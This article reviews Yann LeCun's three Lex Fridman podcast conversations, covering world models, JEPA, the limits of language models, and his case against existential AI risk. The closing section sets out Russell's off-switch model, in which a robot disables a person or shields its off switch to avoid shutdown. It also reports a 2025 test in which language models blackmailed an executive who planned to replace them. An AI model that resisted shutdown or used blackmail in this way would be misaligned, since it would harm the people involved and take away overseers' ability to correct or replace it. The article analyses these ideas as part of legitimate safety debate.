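# Yann LeCun on the Lex Fridman Podcast, 2019 to 2024: world models, AI risk and open-weight models

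## The three conversations and LeCun's plan for machines that learn by prediction

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and a professor at New York University, best known for convolutional networks, a kind of neural network that recognises images. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Lex Fridman, an AI researcher who became an interviewer, has had LeCun on his podcast three times.

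Lex Fridman and Yann LeCun recorded their first podcast episode (no. 36, 2019) at Facebook, where LeCun was chief AI scientist. They talked about HAL 9000, the history of neural networks and how machines might learn as babies do. Their second episode (no. 258, January 2022) is largely about this kind of learning. The third (no. 416, March 2024; *Transcript for Yann Lecun*) came after ChatGPT's release, and much of it is about language models, open-source AI and fears of extinction.

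LeCun left Meta, formerly Facebook, in late 2025, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). His new company, AMI Labs, builds world models, which are systems that predict the results of an action. DoNews' *杨立昆*, a Chinese news page about him, reports that the company raised a seed round of $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with LeCun as executive chairman. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, the company's head of world models, said only that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

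### Learning without labels

In 2019 LeCun told Fridman that self-supervised learning was "basically all I do". The term means training a system to predict hidden or future parts of its own input, with no human labels. He said the algorithms are the same as in supervised learning, but the right answers come from the hidden parts of the input instead of from people. His standard example was BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The trainer removes 15% of the words from a short stretch of text and trains the network to put them back. For video, the trainer would stop a clip partway, have the machine predict what comes next, then play the rest and correct the error.

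By 2022 he was calling this the "dark matter of intelligence", from the title of an article he had written with his colleague Ishan Misra. Astronomers infer that most matter in the universe is of a kind they cannot see, and LeCun claimed similarly that engineers had not yet reproduced the kind of learning that people and animals mostly do. His evidence was how little practice people need. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. The best trial-and-error programs of 2019 took some 80 hours to reach a level at Atari games that a person reaches in 15 minutes, and DeepMind's StarCraft program trained for the equivalent of 200 years. LeCun attributed the difference to background knowledge. Babies spend months watching the world before they can do much in it, and by eight or nine months they expect an unsupported object to fall.

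Fridman objected in 2022 that evolution might have supplied much of this. LeCun agreed that nature hardwires drives, such as hunger or an infant's urge to walk, but argued that each animal has to learn physics. The baby data don't show which view is right, because an ability that appears at eight months could also have matured on a genetic schedule.

His other argument used a cake to compare how much information a machine gets per trial from each kind of learning. In the version he uses in lectures, self-supervised learning is the body of the cake, supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning (learning from reward) is the cherry. In reinforcement learning, the machine occasionally gets one number indicating good or bad. In supervised learning, a label that picks one of 1,000 image categories carries log₂(1,000), or just under 10 bits. In self-supervised learning, the machine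 gets the whole continuation of the video, and a single uncompressed colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels is about 1.6 million bits.

The comparison counts bits, though, and doesn't measure how useful they are. Most of those 1.6 million bits describe details such as carpet texture. LeCun's own later design discards most of them, so the cake analogy is better read as an upper limit on how much there is to learn than as a measure of it.

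### Why words were easy and video was hard

Prediction already worked well for text in 2019 but poorly for video, and LeCun gave the same explanation in all three conversations. If the missing word in a sentence is what a cat is chasing in the kitchen, a network can't predict it with certainty. But a vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 words, so the network can give each one a probability, with most of the total on "mouse" and a little on "lizard". LeCun pointed out in 2022 that when two words were missing, the models of the day predicted each independently, even though the likely prey depends on whether the predator is a lion or a cheetah. This shortcut does little harm. Video has no comparable list to put probabilities on, because the possible next frames form a continuum in a space with as many dimensions as there are pixels.

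The obvious fallback is to have the network make one best guess, and a small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a man on camera is about to turn his head left (−1) or right (+1), each equally often, and the network must output a single number p for where the head will be. If training minimises the squared error, the average penalty is

½(p + 1)² + ½(p − 1)² = p² + 1,

which is smallest at p = 0. So the network learns to predict a head facing straight ahead, the one outcome that never happens. Always guessing "right" would be correct half the time, yet it costs 2 on average, against 1 for the impossible answer. In pixels the result is a smear of both positions, and as LeCun said in 2019, "you can't do planning with blurry predictions".

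One way out is to give the network an extra input, called a latent variable, that stands for whatever the past does not determine. One value of it would then yield the left turn and another the right. LeCun said in 2024 that he and colleagues at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, had worked on video prediction for about ten years and had tried this with several families of image generator. His verdict was "a complete failure essentially". He said the same of a related hope, that a network trained to repair damaged images would form good representations along the way. (A representation is the list of numbers into which a network, the encoder, turns an input.)

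He had changed his mind on that second point. In 2022 he told Fridman that the method in a new FAIR paper on reconstructing masked images "actually works very well". The description fits the masked autoencoder (MAE). In 2024 he named MAE among the methods whose features "are not good".

### Predicting the representation

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which gives up on the pixels. Take a complete image or clip, y, and a damaged copy, x, with a large block masked out, say. An encoder turns x into a representation, Enc(x). A second encoder, usually with the same or nearly the same weights, turns y into Enc(y). Another network, the predictor, receives Enc(x) and outputs its estimate of Enc(y). Training reduces the squared distance between the two:

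‖Pred(Enc(x)) − Enc(y)‖².

This doesn't require the system to redraw the picture. LeCun's example in 2024 was a road lined with trees on a windy day. No one can predict where each leaf will be, and a driver doesn't need to. The encoder can record that the leaves are moving and discard their positions.

Training can therefore lower the error either by improving the predictor or by making the encoder drop whatever the predictor gets wrong. The second option is what makes the method attractive, but taken to its limit it makes the method fail. If the encoder returns the same list c for every input, the predictor only has to return c. The error is then ‖c − c‖² = 0 on every example, but the representation carries no information about the input. This is called collapse, and much of the research on JEPAs is about preventing it.

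The oldest solution, contrastive learning, is partly LeCun's own and dates from the early 1990s. He and his colleagues wanted to verify signatures using an encoding small enough for the 80 bytes on a credit card's magnetic strip. They trained a network to give two signatures by the same person similar representations and to push apart the representations of signatures that didn't match. An encoder that gives every signature the same representation can't meet the second requirement. By 2022 LeCun had become less enthusiastic about the method because two things can differ in too many ways in a long representation, so training needs enormous numbers of mismatched pairs.

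VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation) uses no mismatched pairs and instead puts conditions on the representations themselves. Two versions of one image must have nearly the same representation. Across a batch of images, each number in the representation must vary by at least a set amount, which rules out an encoder that gives every image the same output. The numbers must also not be correlated with one another, or the network could meet the variance condition by repeating the same information in many of them. LeCun told Fridman in 2022 that this was what he was "the most excited about in machine learning in the last 15 years". He acknowledged that the two versions came from distortions researchers chose by hand, such as cropping, rotating and recolouring, and that a network trained to ignore shifts in position is bad at locating objects precisely.

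I-JEPA, a later FAIR system for still images, needs only masking. To avoid collapse, it directly trains only the encoder that receives the masked image, and the weights of the encoder that receives the full image follow as a slow running average. Why this works is not well understood, since a constant encoder would still have zero prediction error, but in practice training tends not to produce one. In *LeWorldModel*, which LeCun co-wrote, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) concede that such procedures do not in general minimise any well-defined objective. They instead add a single term that pushes the representations towards a bell-curve distribution, tested along 1,024 random directions. A constant encoder fails this test because its outputs have no spread.

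None of these cures fully removes the blur problem. If a later decision depends on the direction of the head, the encoder has to keep that information, and training on squared error again pushes the predictor towards an average, now of two representations instead of two pictures. LeCun said in 2019 that a world model needs "some representation of uncertainty", but the basic JEPA predictor gives a single answer. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a variational JEPA that outputs probabilities, though this has so far been shown only in theory and on toy problems.

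### From predictions to plans

A JEPA becomes a world model when the predictor also receives an action. Given the state of the world now and a possible action, it returns the next state. LeCun's use for such a model is decades old and comes from rocketry, where engineers call it model predictive control:

1. Propose a sequence of actions.
2. Run the model forward to see where the sequence leads.
3. Score the final state against an objective, such as the distance to the space station.
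4. Adjust the actions to improve the score, and repeat.
5. Carry out the first step or steps, look again, and plan afresh.

People used the laws of physics to write the model of a rocket. LeCun wants machines to learn their models of everything from water to people's behaviour.

His favourite illustration is a road beside a cliff. A driver with even a crude model of the car can work out that turning the wheel to the right means going over the edge, and so never tries it. A system that learns only from reward, with no model, has to go over the cliff thousands of times before it stops. LeCun added in 2019 that an agent built this way can be stupid in three ways: its model is wrong, its objective is not what its makers wanted, or it fails to find the right actions. (His later proposal for safe AI, guardrails written into the objective, addresses the second.)

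Maes and colleagues show the simplest learned form of the scheme. The goal is a picture, which the encoder turns into a representation, z_goal. The planner then searches for the actions that minimize ‖z_final − z_goal‖², where z_final is the predicted end state. It tries many random action sequences, keeps the best and samples again near them. Because small errors build up with every predicted step, the planner carries out only the first few actions before taking a new observation.

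That build-up is one reason long plans are hard, and LeCun has never claimed to have solved the problem. His example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris, where the objective is to minimize the distance to Paris. The trip splits into getting to the airport and catching a plane. Getting to the airport means going down to the street and hailing a taxi, which requires standing up from the chair, and so on down to muscle commands every millisecond. Nobody could plan the whole trip at the lowest level, partly because it would take too much computation and partly because the traveller doesn't yet know how long the taxi will take. The planner needs several levels of description, and it should learn them rather than get them from a programmer. LeCun called this "something we have no idea how to solve" in 2022, and said in 2024 that "nobody really knows how to do this in AI."

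Hierarchical planning has made some progress since. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the architecture to driving, cites work from the same year that shows the potential of hierarchical planning. In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a JEPA for robots predicts the result of a whole skill at once and leaves the motor commands to a separate policy. That system has two levels, and planning LeCun's example of a trip to Paris would take many more.

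### What the JEPA systems can do

V-JEPA, which was new when LeCun spoke to Fridman in 2024, extended I-JEPA to video. LeCun's group masked the same region across 16 frames and trained the network to predict the representation of the full clip. He called it his group's first system to learn good representations of video. He also mentioned preliminary signs that it could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing.

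A year later, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *V-JEPA 2*, training an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on top, so that the score would reflect what the encoder had already learned. On Something-Something v2, a set of short clips of people handling objects, the classifier named the action correctly 77.3% of the time. The encoder's training data also included unlabelled clips from that collection, though the researchers kept the validation videos out of the large YouTube pool they drew on.

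For the robot test, they kept the encoder frozen and trained a new predictor of 300 million parameters, this time with actions as an input, on less than 62 hours of robot video from a public dataset. They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed none of that video. Given an image of the goal, and with no reward or training for the task, the arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere. This is the best evidence for LeCun's plan so far, because the system learned almost entirely by watching rather than acting. The test also shows the gap he had admitted to, since the researchers supplied the intermediate goals and the system planned only the movements to reach each one.

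Work from 2026 has mostly made the method cheaper. The LeWorldModel system of Maes and colleagues has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large ready-made encoders, and on Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into position, its success rate was 18% higher than that of the closest earlier method. Its tests, however, were small simulated tasks. *UniJEPA* (2026) sets several generations side by side:

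| Model | Naming actions, Something-Something v2 (%) | Anticipating actions, Epic-Kitchens-100 (recall at 5, %) | Planning success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA (2024) | 67.4 | 31.8 | – |
| DINO-WM (2024) | – | – | 74.6 |
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | 77.3 | 39.7 | 71.2 |
| LeWorldModel (2026) | – | – | 68.9 |
| UniJEPA (2026) | 78.1 | 40.6 | 75.8 |

"Recall at 5" is the share of cases in which the right action is among the model's five best guesses. DINO-WM builds its world model on a ready-made image encoder. Recognition scores rose by ten points between 2024 and 2025 and by less than one point after that. Planning success has hardly changed in two years.

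### The rivals that generate video

In 2024, LeCun said of building a world model, "You're not going to be able to do this with generative models." The timing was awkward because OpenAI had shown Sora, which turned text into up to a minute of realistic video, only weeks before. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) goes further, producing up to a minute of 1440p video along a camera path that the user sets while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions. In November, World Labs (2026) published a version that lets users explore such scenes in real time.

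So "complete failure" was wrong as a forecast about making video. The systems that succeeded mostly used diffusion, in which a network starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. The noise serves the same purpose as the latent variable that LeCun's group couldn't get to work. In the head-turning example, about half the starting noises would produce a clear video of a left turn, and the rest a clear video of a right turn.

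His narrower claim, that generating every pixel is a wasteful way to plan, has held up better. *From Generation to Simulation* reports that V-JEPA 2's robot planner needed about 16 seconds per action, while a planner that generated pixels needed about 4 minutes under comparable conditions. Faster generators will narrow that gap, but a planner has to run its model on many possible action sequences before each move, so a model that generates video in real time for one viewer is still slow for planning.

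Generative models can also be used without planning in them. Maes and colleagues list several that simulate games such as Minecraft and Counter-Strike. Agents can train in these simulations and so need less experience of the real game. Many of these models depend on recorded rewards, which a JEPA does not need. Still, they are world models that predict the consequences of actions, and they generate what LeCun said a world model should leave out.

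## Why LeCun thought language models would not reach human-level intelligence

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, Fridman asked LeCun why autoregressive language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, would not lead to superhuman intelligence. LeCun answered that an intelligent system has to understand the physical world, remember things persistently, reason, and plan, and that language models did none of these or did them only "in a very primitive way". He still thought the models were useful enough to support a whole industry. He also did not share the common complaint that they are "just statistics". When Fridman raised it in 2022, LeCun replied that intelligence might well be a particular kind of statistics too.

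He said less about memory than about the other three. In 2019 he had compared the memory a reasoning machine needs with three kinds in the brain: one that fades within about 20 seconds, one in the hippocampus that keeps track of where the lifts are in a building you have just entered, and a lasting one in the connections between neurons. A language model has its trained weights and the text it is currently processing, but little like the hippocampal memory. Chatbots now save notes from old conversations and paste them into new ones, which helps but doesn't change the network's weights.

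### Whether text contains enough

LeCun's doubts about learning from text predate ChatGPT. In 2019 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a machine doesn't need a body but does need "grounding", some acquaintance with the world that words describe. In the sentence "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader who knows how containers work can tell that "it" is the trophy, and that "it" would be the suitcase if "big" were changed to "small". LeCun doubted that language could carry enough of this knowledge. Models trained only on text learned to resolve such sentences within a few years, so the example was a poor one. His wider claim was that many facts about the world are never written down.

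By 2024 he had put numbers on it. A typical model trained on 10¹³ tokens of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 s × 2 × 10⁷ bytes/s ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

He rounded this to 10¹⁵, fifty times the text.

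LeCun has since redone this calculation with a very different result. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on an interview clip, says he counted 20 to 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. He now puts the optic nerve at 2 megabytes a second, so the child also gets about 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun said in 2019 that a person's two eyes have about two million nerve fibres, so the new figure amounts to one byte per fibre per second instead of ten. The fifty-to-one gap has gone, but he still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. His argument evidently depends on the claim that the child's data contain things the text leaves out, rather than on the byte count.

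Fridman objected in 2024 that text is already compressed. Someone who writes "the cup fell and broke" has discarded millions of pixels and kept what matters. LeCun conceded this ("You're right about that") but argued that the compression is a problem, because self-supervised learning works by finding redundancy, where one part of the input helps to predict another, and video has far more redundancy than text. But the method had worked on text and failed on video pixels, the opposite of what redundancy alone would predict. LeCun explained the failure by the lack of a way to put probabilities on video frames. His claim about redundancy can therefore still be true, but it has little evidence of its own.

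Fridman also thought a reader could work out how gravity works from enough jokes about dropped mugs. LeCun answered that people don't bother to tell each other what everyone knows, and that most of what babies learn is "just not present in text". Neither had a measurement to support his view. Children born blind complicate LeCun's calculation of visual data, since they receive none of it and still grow up intelligent. He said, however, that touch has a similar bandwidth.

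Many current models train on images as well as text. In 2024 LeCun called this "cheating" because it used language to make up for weak vision, and he wanted machines to learn how the world works before anyone added language. His colleagues at Meta later followed that order when they connected their video encoder, V-JEPA 2, to a language model. The V-JEPA 2 paper's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, reports a score of 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. Fridman had suggested a similar combination, in which a JEPA would handle the physical world and a language model on top would book the plane ticket, and LeCun had said "Sure". His argument about text concerns what a system learns from, and it allows for a language model as one of the parts.

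### Errors that multiply

When Fridman asked about hallucinations, the fluent false statements that language models produce, LeCun replied with some probability. Each new token has some chance e of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If those chances are independent and nothing ever brings the answer back, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the chance of an error at each token, e, is 0.01, the probability that an answer contains no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007 for 500 tokens, about a page.

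LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". His formula also assumes that an answer never recovers from an error, which matters even more. Suppose that a model that has gone wrong recovers with probability r at each later token. The probability that it is on track then levels off at r/(r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this is 0.1/0.11, or about 91%, whether the text runs to 500 tokens or 500,000. LeCun's formula is the special case r = 0, and he gave no reason to think that r is zero. Newer models often write that a step looks wrong and then redo it.

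The most extreme test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose steps a computer can check, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers. If each line carried an independent risk of an error that couldn't be fixed, an even chance of a flawless proof would require fewer than one error in about 25 million lines. That accuracy is unnecessary because Lean rejects a bad step and the writer can try again. LeCun's worry about long answers still has some force when a model gives medical advice, because nothing comparable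 tells it that a step is wrong.

Fridman suggested that truth might exert a "gravitational pull", since the training text presumably contains more of it than of any one falsehood. LeCun disagreed and raised a different problem. Developers can fine-tune a model on the 80% or so of questions that most people ask, but there are vastly more possible prompts, and someone can always find one that breaks the model. A string of random characters or an English question with a few words swapped into another language could do it. He thought the result would be "a giant lookup table". Error correction wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from unfamiliar questions rather than long answers.

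### The same work for every token

LeCun's argument about computation also goes back to 2019. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, has a fixed number of layers and therefore takes a fixed number of steps. Reasoning, he said, requires repeating a process and updating the stored knowledge each time. In 2024 he said that a language model does the same amount of computation for each token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible to answer, whereas people spend longer on harder problems. When asked, he agreed that this was a fundamental flaw.

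He also mentioned a way around this limit, which is that total computation is proportional to the number of tokens. That number isn't fixed, so a model can do more computation by generating more tokens. Each token also goes back into the network as input, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps. This allows the repeated updating that a single pass through the layers cannot provide.

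OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, six months after the interview. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It can write a few hundred tokens for an easy question and tens of thousands for a hard one. LeCun's argument works against a model that has to answer at once, but it applies much less to a reasoning model, which can write as much as it needs first.

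### Right about the ability, wrong about the design

LeCun had predicted part of this. He told Fridman that "over the next few years" many systems would gain the ability to plan an answer before giving it, and they soon did. He compared the change to the difference between a chess master playing a beginner on instinct and the same master thinking hard against an equal.

He made another prediction in the same breath, that the blueprint of those systems would be "extremely different" from autoregressive models. In his version, a network takes a question x and a representation z of a possible answer, and returns a single number F(x, z), which is near zero if the answer is good and large if it is bad. The system starts with a rough z and improves it in small steps of size η:

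z ← z − η ∂F/∂z.

When F stops falling, a simple decoder turns z into English or French, so the system finishes its reasoning before it produces the first word. A language model could get some of the same benefit by generating many answers and picking the best, but LeCun called this "incredibly wasteful". He also wanted developers to minimise reinforcement learning.

The public record contradicts him on both points. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the training method for its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The company applied reinforcement learning to an ordinary next-token language model, rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems and code that passed tests. The model's chains of reasoning grew longer during training. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less about their newest models, but LeCun doesn't suggest that they have adopted his blueprint. In a December 2025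 interview, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he described the industry's route to superintelligence as bigger language models, more synthetic data, thousands of hired human teachers and "new tweaks on RL", and said, "It's just never going to work."

LeCun deserves some credit for the order of training. R1's developers trained it on prediction first and reward last, as in his cake analogy, and learning from reward is much faster for a network that has already been trained on most of the internet. A proof checker also does something like the job of F, scoring candidate answers while the system is still working. But the system searches through strings of text, which he thought too wasteful.

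### Proofs and dishwashers

In 2024 LeCun said that language models could make only the kinds of plans they had trained on, and would otherwise "regurgitate the template". Open problems test this well because no one has yet written a solution to copy. De Toffoli and Duede describe several results from 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September and hundreds of further solutions in October, and the Riemann proof followed in November. OpenAI's "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026) added a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. After these results, the claim that language models "can't really reason" is no longer defensible in mathematics.

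De Toffoli and Duede object that such proofs give people no understanding, but their objection concerns the purpose of mathematics rather than the models' abilities. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, raises an objection closer to LeCun's. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) points out that Alpöge guided the work for months and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. That limits what the Riemann proof shows about whether AI can work independently. It seems less likely that mathematicians guided each of October's hundreds of results in the same way.

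LeCun's reply is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that chess and integrals are easy for computers but things any child does without thinking are hard. In 2024 he said that models could pass the bar exam, but no machine could learn to drive as quickly as a teenager, or clear the table and fill the dishwasher on the first try, as a ten-year-old can. He made the same argument at a Seoul event in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He granted that next-word prediction works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said there were no robots that could do a task without being trained on it and no level-5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. In July he had gone further, saying in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* that language models are "completely useless, essentially"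 for video and industrial sensor data.

There is still no level-5 car. In 2019 LeCun described how Waymo, Google's sister company, got close by restricting its cars to some 100 square kilometres of Phoenix, with wide roads, good weather, expensive sensors and a complete map. Waymo now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, but only in areas it has prepared. But "completely useless" is an overstatement. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot controller, π0.5, that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Its engineers had built it on a model pretrained on images and text. It was slow, made mistakes and was far less capable than LeCun's ten-year-old.

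His examples also confuse whether a machine can do something with how much practice it needs. A driving program that takes millions of hours to train can be installed in every car the next day, whereas each teenager has to learn separately. V-JEPA 2, the best robot result from his own approach, still relied on researchers for its intermediate goals. The lack of household robots is good evidence that the physical world is hard for machines, but it doesn't yet favour his method over the others.

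### "General" intelligence and the timetable

LeCun dislikes the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, because he thinks human intelligence is not at all general. In 2019 he gave two arguments based on the million or so nerve fibres that leave one eye. First, if a surgeon shuffled the fibres at random, even in infancy, the brain would never learn to see as well, because its visual neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, which suits input where neighbouring points are related. Second, he treats each fibre as a switch that is on or off. With n switches there are 2ⁿ patterns, and a recogniser gives a yes or no for each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible recognisers. Two switches allow 16. With a million, the brain can compute only a minute fraction of the possible recognisers, and LeCun thinks people feel their intelligence is general only because they can't imagine the rest.

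Fridman replied that he is impressed by how many different fields a person can learn, and LeCun was content with "human-level". LeCun later settled on "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, which he pronounces like the French word for friend. It also became the name of his company. In a February 2025 talk that Language Log transcribes, he still called AGI "kind of a misnomer".

In 2024 LeCun also said that intelligence is a collection of skills and that two minds can't be ranked on a single scale, since orangutans are better than people at living in a forest. This describes the language models of 2026 rather well, but it also weakens his own frequent ranking of language models below cats.

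LeCun has always been cautious about predicting dates. In 2019 he compared the work to climbing a mountain with perhaps 50 more hidden behind it, and in 2022 he wasn't sure whether self-supervised learning would lead to human-level intelligence or only to a cat's. In 2024 he said that building one system that could learn from video, remember, reason and plan at several levels would take "at least a decade and probably much more", which means 2034 at the earliest. His recent statements are mostly about how to reach human-level intelligence. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested was counting on language models to reach human level, and called this "complete BS".

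The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published a very different forecast in November 2026. Its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" reports that all the authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast about researchers could come true without refuting LeCun, since an AI could do research without being able to load a dishwasher. But such systems could then work on robots and world models too, and a timetable based on the pace of human research would no longer be a useful guide.

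Recent surprises have mostly supported forecasts of faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof was announced, forecasters still expected one in 2035. The decade in LeCun's forecast has more than seven years left, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. But he had listed reasoning among the things that would "take a while", and the first reasoning models came out that same year.

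## Why LeCun thought AI would not escape human control

Fridman's first question to LeCun on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019 was whether HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was flawed or even evil. HAL decides to get rid of the astronauts because they might interfere with its mission. LeCun said HAL was neither, and called it an example of "value misalignment". He said that if people give a powerful machine an objective without constraints such as not killing anyone, it will do damaging things to reach that objective.

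LeCun wasn't alarmed that machines might do bad things if nothing stopped them, because he thought people had been dealing with the same problem in each other for millennia. Societies pass laws that penalize bad behavior, and LeCun saw a legal code as an objective function, the score that a machine is designed to improve. When Fridman asked how he would improve HAL, LeCun said he wouldn't ask it to keep secrets and tell lies. He also suggested hardwired rules like the oath that doctors take, though he thought Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics were impractical. But he found the whole question "a little too abstract" until someone had some idea how to design an autonomous machine.

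That September he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people wrongly equate intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, replied at length. A transcript of the exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019), records LeCun's answers to his critics in more detail than any of the podcasts do.

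LeCun and Fridman hardly discussed existential risk, the possibility that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control, on the podcast in 2022. LeCun said that social drives are not part of intelligence, citing octopuses, which never know their parents and barely meet one another yet become very clever in less than a year. He also predicted that autonomous machines would have emotions, since a machine that can foresee a bad outcome and tries to avoid it has something like fear. He imagined a household robot that decides to leave its owner and work for someone else, but focused on whether the owner could erase the private information it had learned. He spent only a sentence or two on the worry about machines smarter than people, saying that they would amplify human intelligence.

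In June 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in Toronto's Munk Debate against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion beforehand, and a few percentage points fewer did afterwards. LeCun's side won because the rules count the change in votes, although most of the audience still supported the motion.

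On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 he finally gave the argument in full. It has five premises:

1. Superintelligence will arrive gradually and not as a single event.
2. A machine will want to dominate people only if someone builds that desire into it.
3. Engineers can build AI that pursues its objectives within guardrails, such as obeying humans.
4. They can correct the guardrails step by step, as they did with the design of turbojets.
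5. Many groups will build AI, so good systems can police any that go rogue.

### Gradual arrival

LeCun told Fridman that nobody would discover the secret of superintelligence and switch it on. Developers would first have systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot, and would improve the guardrails as they made the systems more intelligent. Fridman brought up nuclear weapons, where getting them first mattered a great deal. LeCun answered that AI breakthroughs spread too fast for being first to matter as much. He said that others reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, within three months and without detailed information. He explained that people are more willing to try something once they know it is possible, and that engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs.

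The record mostly supports him on this point. Each generation of language models has built on the last, and no company has gained a large lead over all the others. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced proofs of famous open problems within about two months of each other.

But gradual progress can be fast. Bengio argued in 2019 that as systems become more powerful, mistakes in their objectives do more harm and leave people less time to react. LeCun's premise therefore supports his conclusion only if the guardrails improve as quickly as the systems do. Richard Mallah, another participant in the Facebook exchange, doubted they would, because companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

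### Whether a machine would want power

LeCun supported the second premise with evidence from animals. He said in 2024 that humans, baboons, chimpanzees and wolves have a hardwired desire to dominate because they are social species. Orangutans live mostly alone and lack it, though they are "as smart as we are, almost". The Scientific American article adds that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do, and that AI never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct. It also mentions that male orangutans sometimes fight over females. Evidently they can fight a rival over something they want without having a general wish to dominate.

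His critics made much the same point about machines. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since both make success more likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off.

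Russell said that a toy model was enough to prove that a robot could act to protect itself without a survival instinct. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and nothing for anything else, and a person will switch it off with probability p before it delivers the coffee. Its expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone, and 1 if it can press a button that disables the person. Pressing the button is therefore the best choice however small p is, although nobody gave the robot a survival instinct. HAL fits this pattern too. LeCun blamed HAL's objective on the podcast, whereas his article says that HAL acted out of self-preservation, but in Russell's model the objective leads to self-preservation.

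LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. He is right in the toy model. If the designers subtract a penalty c for disabling the person, the robot compares 1 − c with 1 − p and leaves the person alone whenever c is greater than p, so a penalty larger than 1 always works.

Zador suggested that a sufficiently powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he wanted to prevent that too. The penalty for disabling a person doesn't cover force fields, so the robot would still get its full reward of 1 if it built one. The designers would have to add a penalty for that, another for hiding, and another for talking the person out of switching it off. Mallah thought there were too many such exceptions to write down.

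LeCun had two other replies. The first was that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. That is true of delivering coffee, but Elliot Olds had opened the exchange with the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a task that never ends. LeCun's second reply was that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives" than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate. This may be true of animals, whose instincts compete with their plans, but a planner of the kind LeCun wants to build will take any intermediate step that improves the predicted result enough.

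Some evidence came in 2025, when Anthropic tested language models from several developers in a simulated company. The models read emails showing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and many resorted to blackmail.

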